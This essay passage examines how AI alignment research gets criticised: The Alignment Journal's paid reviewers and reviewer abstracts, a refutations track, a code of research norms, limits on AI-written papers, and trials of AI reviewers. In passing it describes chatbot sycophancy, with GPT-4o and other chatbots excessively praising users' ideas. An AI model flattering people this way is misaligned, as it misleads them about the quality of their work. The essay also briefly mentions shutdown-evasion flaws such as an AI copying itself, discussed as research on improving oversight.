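Jess Riedel, a physicist, and Dan MacKinlay, a former research scientist at Australia's national science agency, manage *The Alignment Journal*. At first the journal invited selected authors to submit, but on 22 October 2026 MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in the journal that anyone could. Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game". Christiano, Irving and Hutter are advisers.

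These are some of the best informed people in the field, but many of them learned the subject in the same circles as the likely authors. The journal tries to compensate by recruiting reviewers from neighbouring disciplines. Once a paper passes the editors' first check, the journal lists it publicly and any researcher can volunteer to review it. Authors can suggest reviewers, but editors normally invite at most one of the people suggested.

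The journal's most unusual feature is the reviewer abstract, which it now calls a review summary. At an ordinary journal, weeks of expert reading produce only a decision to accept or reject. This journal also has one of the reviewers write a few paragraphs for readers on the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, which it prints beside the author's abstract. It instructs reviewers to describe a fault instead of calling the paper weak, so that readers can judge for themselves.

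The organisers had tried this at ODYSSEY, the 2025 edition of a conference series on alignment theory. Demski had submitted a paper about when an AI that reasons in a certain way would choose not to rewrite itself. In his reviewer abstract, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann explains the two main results and warns that the theorems rest on strong assumptions, including that copies of the agent can recognise one another and coordinate. Readers therefore learn which assumptions to question before starting the paper.

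The journal expects to pay $500 to $2,000 per review. One possible formula is:

pay = ($100 + $20 per page) + $100 for each week early + $300 for the reviewer abstract

An excellent review doubles the part in brackets. An adequate review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one, delivered two weeks early with the reviewer abstract, would earn $1,500. The organisers consider about $3,000 per paper reasonable because a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

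At ODYSSEY the rates were lower. Reviewers could earn $200 for a useful review or $400 for an excellent one, and another $100 for the abstract. Each paper cost about $850, based on two and a half reviews at an average of $300 plus the abstract. First reports came in promptly, but reviewers were slower to respond once the conference was over. The organisers suspected that they should pay for the whole conversation, not just the first report, though they couldn't separate the effect of the money from that of the conference deadline. They had neither sent the payments nor surveyed the reviewers when they wrote this. There was also no unpaid comparison group, so the trial shows that the scheme is workable but provides little evidence on whether payment improves criticism.

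Paying reviewers has failed before. The author of The Scholarly Kitchen's *Credit for peer review* (2018) recalled that one publisher, the Company of Biologists, used to pay $25 a review and stopped because the reviewers themselves found the paperwork too much trouble. A payment of $1,000 is worth some paperwork. It also creates new problems, which the journal lists itself. Editors might favour their friends, reviewers might resent a low mark for quality, and some government staff and foreign students can't accept the money. (They could have it sent to a charity instead.)

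### Objections that may stay private

Authors don't have to endorse the reviewer abstract. If they dislike it and can't persuade the reviewers or editors to change it, they can withdraw the paper, and the journal then publishes nothing.

Suppose a reviewer writes that a method for making an AI accept shutdown fails if the AI can copy itself. The author thinks this makes the paper look worthless and withdraws it. The journal requires every author to post a preprint before submitting, so the paper stays online without the caveat. Editors would first look for wording that both sides could accept, and at ODYSSEY there was very little conflict over the abstracts. Withdrawals may therefore be rare, but the possibility of one still gives an author some power to get an objection softened.

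Rejection will probably hide more objections than withdrawal. The journal plans to publish reviewer abstracts only for papers it accepts, so no abstract will describe a flaw serious enough to get a paper rejected. Because the journal lists papers under review, outsiders could tell that one was never published, but not why. The tentative rules let reviewers post their own comments elsewhere, without the author's replies, but don't require them to. Publishing a paragraph on each rejected paper would fix this, but it would also deter authors, whom a new journal needs.

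When submissions opened, the Alignment Journal's homepage showed four papers under review and none published. Those four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three. One of the papers, *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review*, focuses on the limitations of 23 methods for controlling a superintelligent AI, including shutdown buttons, debate and Scientist AI. If it passes review, newcomers will have a resource closer to the ELK contest's list of counterexamples, but covering much more of the field.

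However, many proposals will never reach these reviewers. According to the Alignment Journal's scope statement, a submission should make a claim that would still matter without any particular model or dataset, such as a theorem or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". The editors particularly want counterexamples, refutations, and attempts at formalisation that failed for a clear reason. They turn away essays that set out an agenda or position without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and for now they are unlikely to review work on AI's effects on society.

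Armstrong's utility indifference and the crane problem would have qualified, but Musk's proposal to make AI curious, Hinton's to give it maternal instincts, and Li's reply about human dignity would not. The limit is sensible for a small journal whose editors can't judge everything, though it leaves out the proposals that most people have heard of.

### Giving refutations a place to appear

Machine-learning conferences, where most reviewed safety papers appear, have no regular way to correct papers they have accepted. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose that the big conferences add a separate "Refutations and Critiques" track. They describe a researcher who found that a new training method had beaten the standard one only because its inventors had tuned the standard one badly. The researcher said so on Twitter but never wrote a paper about it, because the field would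 not have valued one.

The track would publish such findings in a prestigious, peer-reviewed venue. Each refutation would be linked to the paper it criticises, and that paper's authors would take part in the review. Reviewers would accept only criticism that is rigorous, constructive and about something central to the original paper. Schaeffer and colleagues want a separate track because reviewers in the main one are often indifferent to the work being criticised, and a few have ties to it.

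Schaeffer and colleagues discuss several objections to a special conference track for refutations. One is that conferences already accept some refutations and have given at least one an award. A track could also attract nitpicking and feuds, and refutations can themselves be wrong. One team reported that a defence against manipulated images did not work, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise the claim. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that strict standards and the original authors' involvement would catch most of these problems, which is plausible but untested.

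Making refutations visible is harder. The critical letters in *Nature* and *Science* also had prestige, but most scientists who cited the criticised papers did not cite the letters. A link on the original paper's page would help only people who visit that page. The track's criteria would also include how influential the refuted work is, so it would do little to encourage refutations of an obscure plan that a company is about to carry out.

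Some proposals are too vague to refute. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini on InstaHide, a method for hiding private data. Its inventors never defined "private", which Carlini complained made it "impossible to ever write a paper that claims to break it". Yudkowsky had much the same difficulty with the proposal that an AI "just make suggestions".

### A code for safety research

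Navaie's code of July 2026 would change what researchers have to do before anyone criticises them. Its eight principles include publishing failed results, matching the strength of each claim to the evidence, and printing critical reports beside the paper. For any major safety claim, researchers would have to commission at least one hostile replication, in which an independent team tries to break the result. Anyone who withholds data for security reasons would have to list what is missing, explain why, and say when they will reconsider.

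A scorer gives a paper 0, 1 or 2 on each principle. In a trial on eight alignment papers, the scorers agreed with a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the three scores were equally common, scorers would agree by chance a third of the time, and a kappa of 0.79 would mean they agreed on about 86 per cent of scores. People can therefore apply the code consistently, but the trial didn't test whether papers with high scores are more often right.

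An obvious objection is that a hostile replication of a large training run could cost as much as the original, and outsiders may not have access to the model. Navaie also acknowledges that anyone who adopts the code alone is at a disadvantage, since they publish their failures while competitors don't. Journals, funders and laboratories would have to demand it together. Researchers might also learn to score well without being more careful. Navaie proposes seven safeguards against this and stresses that a good score doesn't certify any AI system as safe.

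The code encourages devil's advocates, which looks like a weak recommendation because Nemeth, who studied dissent, found them less useful than people who really disagree. The hostile replication is better designed, because a team that shows a result is wrong has evidence, whatever its members privately believe.

### Proposals written with a chatbot

Someone with an idea for aligning AI once had to explain it to another person, whose confusion was often the first sign of a problem. Now they can develop it for weeks with a chatbot whose replies call it brilliant. Chatbot flattery became notorious in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o praise users excessively. Someone who develops an idea this way may end up with 40 pages of definitions and equations that would take a reviewer days to check, even if they took only a weekend to produce.

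LessWrong's March 2025 policy is meant to return some of the work of checking to the author. Under the policy, people who write with AI help should spend at least a minute on every 50 words, or 40 minutes on a 2,000-word post. They should also leave out anything they have not checked or do not understand, and avoid the stock style of an AI assistant. Moderators cannot verify how long someone spent on a post, but they look at every newcomer's first contribution and can reject it.

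In October 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Such a cap restrains prolific submitters but doesn't stop thousands of people from submitting one weak paper each, and it can delay a careful critic who has three papers to submit in the same month.

Reviewers who sign the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* decline to review papers whose prose seems mostly AI-generated, because they can't tell whether the authors chose the claims and would defend them. The signatories admit that AI prose is an imperfect guide to this and don't regard the pledge as a long-term solution. The pledge could also penalise an author who thought hard about an idea and then had a chatbot write it up in better English.

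Journals disagree about AI-written papers. Seth Lazar, a senior editor of the Alignment Journal, also edits *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing* (OSPAIC), which refuses papers written by AI. The Alignment Journal lets authors and reviewers use AI freely and holds them responsible for the result. It plans to give editors results from an AI-text detector as a reason to look more closely, since obviously AI-written text still tends to go with poor work. Riedel expects that editors can reject bad submissions by hand at first, but is unsure how soon they will need automatic tools.

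All these rules are about protecting the time of the people who might find a flaw. None of them finds one.

### What AI reviewers find

The same technology can also be used to criticise papers. In the largest trial so far, at the major AI conference AAAI-26, all 22,977 papers sent for full review received one AI-written review, without a score or recommendation, alongside the human ones. The Alignment Journal, which surveyed such experiments before planning its own, reports that each AI review cost less than a dollar and that the full set took under 24 hours to produce.

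In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine quality measures. The AI reviews were furthest ahead at spotting technical errors, raising points nobody had considered, and suggesting clearer presentation. Of the reviewers, 46.6 per cent said the AI had caught problems that humans would struggle to catch, and 49.4 per cent said it had missed things that humans would catch. Only 13.8 per cent said it had changed their evaluation. Its typical faults were nitpicking, long-windedness, occasional misreadings, and poor judgement of whether a paper was new or important.

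The survey recorded opinions about errors. No respondent had a complete list of a paper's errors, so the figures can't show what share the AI or the humans found. The pilot also used a model from 2025, and current models are much stronger, so the pilot probably understates what an AI reviewer can find today.

The pattern still matters for safety proposals because their worst flaws are often not technical errors. For instance, Soares and colleagues' proof about the stop button was correct, so a reviewer who checked only the algebra would have missed the unstoppable cranes.

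Smaller experiments support the same conclusion. *NEJM AI*, a medical journal, tried GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on clinical trials that its editors already expected to accept. The models flagged implausible sample sizes and incomplete descriptions of how patients were assigned to treatments, which some human reviewers had missed. The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, found that the best models' ratings agreed with human ratings about as well as humans agreed with one another. That comparison covered only 33 to 45 papers, and a model that agrees with human reviewers may well miss the same problems they do.

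In an experiment at the ICLR 2025 conference, AI checked more than 20,000 randomly chosen human reviews for vague remarks and for complaints the paper had already answered, then privately suggested changes to the reviewers. Twenty-seven per cent of the reviewers who got suggestions revised their reviews. Judges who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89 per cent of the time. This is the best evidence discussed here because the reviews were chosen at random, but a clearer review may still miss a paper's most important flaw.

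The Alignment Journal may buy specialised AI reports for roughly $30 to $50 per paper. Reviewers would see these only after submitting their own reviews, which keeps them from all anchoring on the same list of faults. Similarly, people in a pre-mortem write down their reasons for the imagined failure before anyone speaks.

An AI review does not help if the author has already checked the paper with the same model. The model will tend to miss the same flaws both times, and the paper will appear to have passed two checks.

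Human reviewers may also have AI do the work without saying so. PREreview, a site where anyone can review preprints, has found reviews that seem to be AI-written but don't declare it. It has also found reviewers who declare their use of AI but publish many reviews very quickly. Sansing (2026), in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*, says the site still expects people to write all the reviews and wants AI use to be visible without punishing it.

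In 2025, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Xiaoli Xu proposed having an AI settle disputes between reviewers and authors. Their experiments concern one paper that ICLR had rejected. They argue that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that judging a dispute after hearing both sides is easier still, so an AI could become a good judge before it becomes a good reviewer. The same hope inspired debate between AI systems, and the obfuscated arguments problem applies here too. If the reviewer knows that a long argument is wrong but can't say where, the judge may side with the author.

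### How anyone could tell

Each measure helps an objection past a different point, so each needs its own test.

| Measure | Stage it helps with | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Forum comments | Writing down | Unpopular posts also get at least one informed objection |
| Annual review | Finding, answering | Authors correct old posts after a critical review |
| Paid reviewers | Finding, answering | They find more known flaws than unpaid reviewers of the same papers |
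| Reviewer abstracts | Reaching supporters | Later papers that use a result also repeat its caveats |
| Refutations track | Writing down, reaching supporters | Far more than 10 to 15 per cent of papers citing the original also cite the refutation |
| Code of norms | Finding, writing down | Independent teams confirm high-scoring papers more often than low-scoring ones |
| Limits on AI-written submissions | Finding, by saving reviewers' time | Reviewers spend longer on each paper, and good newcomers still get through |
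| AI reviewers | Finding | They find known flaws that people miss, with few false alarms |

Several of these tests need papers with known flaws. An editor could ask willing authors to plant a flaw, then send some papers to paid reviewers and others to unpaid ones. Suppose unpaid reviewers catch half of all planted flaws and paid ones catch 70 per cent. With 20 flaws in each group, unpaid reviewers would be expected to catch 10 and paid ones 14, a difference that chance could easily produce. Detecting such a difference reliably would take about 90 flaws in each group, and a small journal would probably need several years of submissions to reach that number.

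A cheaper way to test reviewers is to give them old papers with known mistakes. One candidate is the early preprint on prover-estimator debate. Three outsiders found that its main theorem was wrong. Human reviewers who have not followed the subject could take this test now. The correction may be in an AI reviewer's training data, so its test would need a mistake that nobody has publicly reported.
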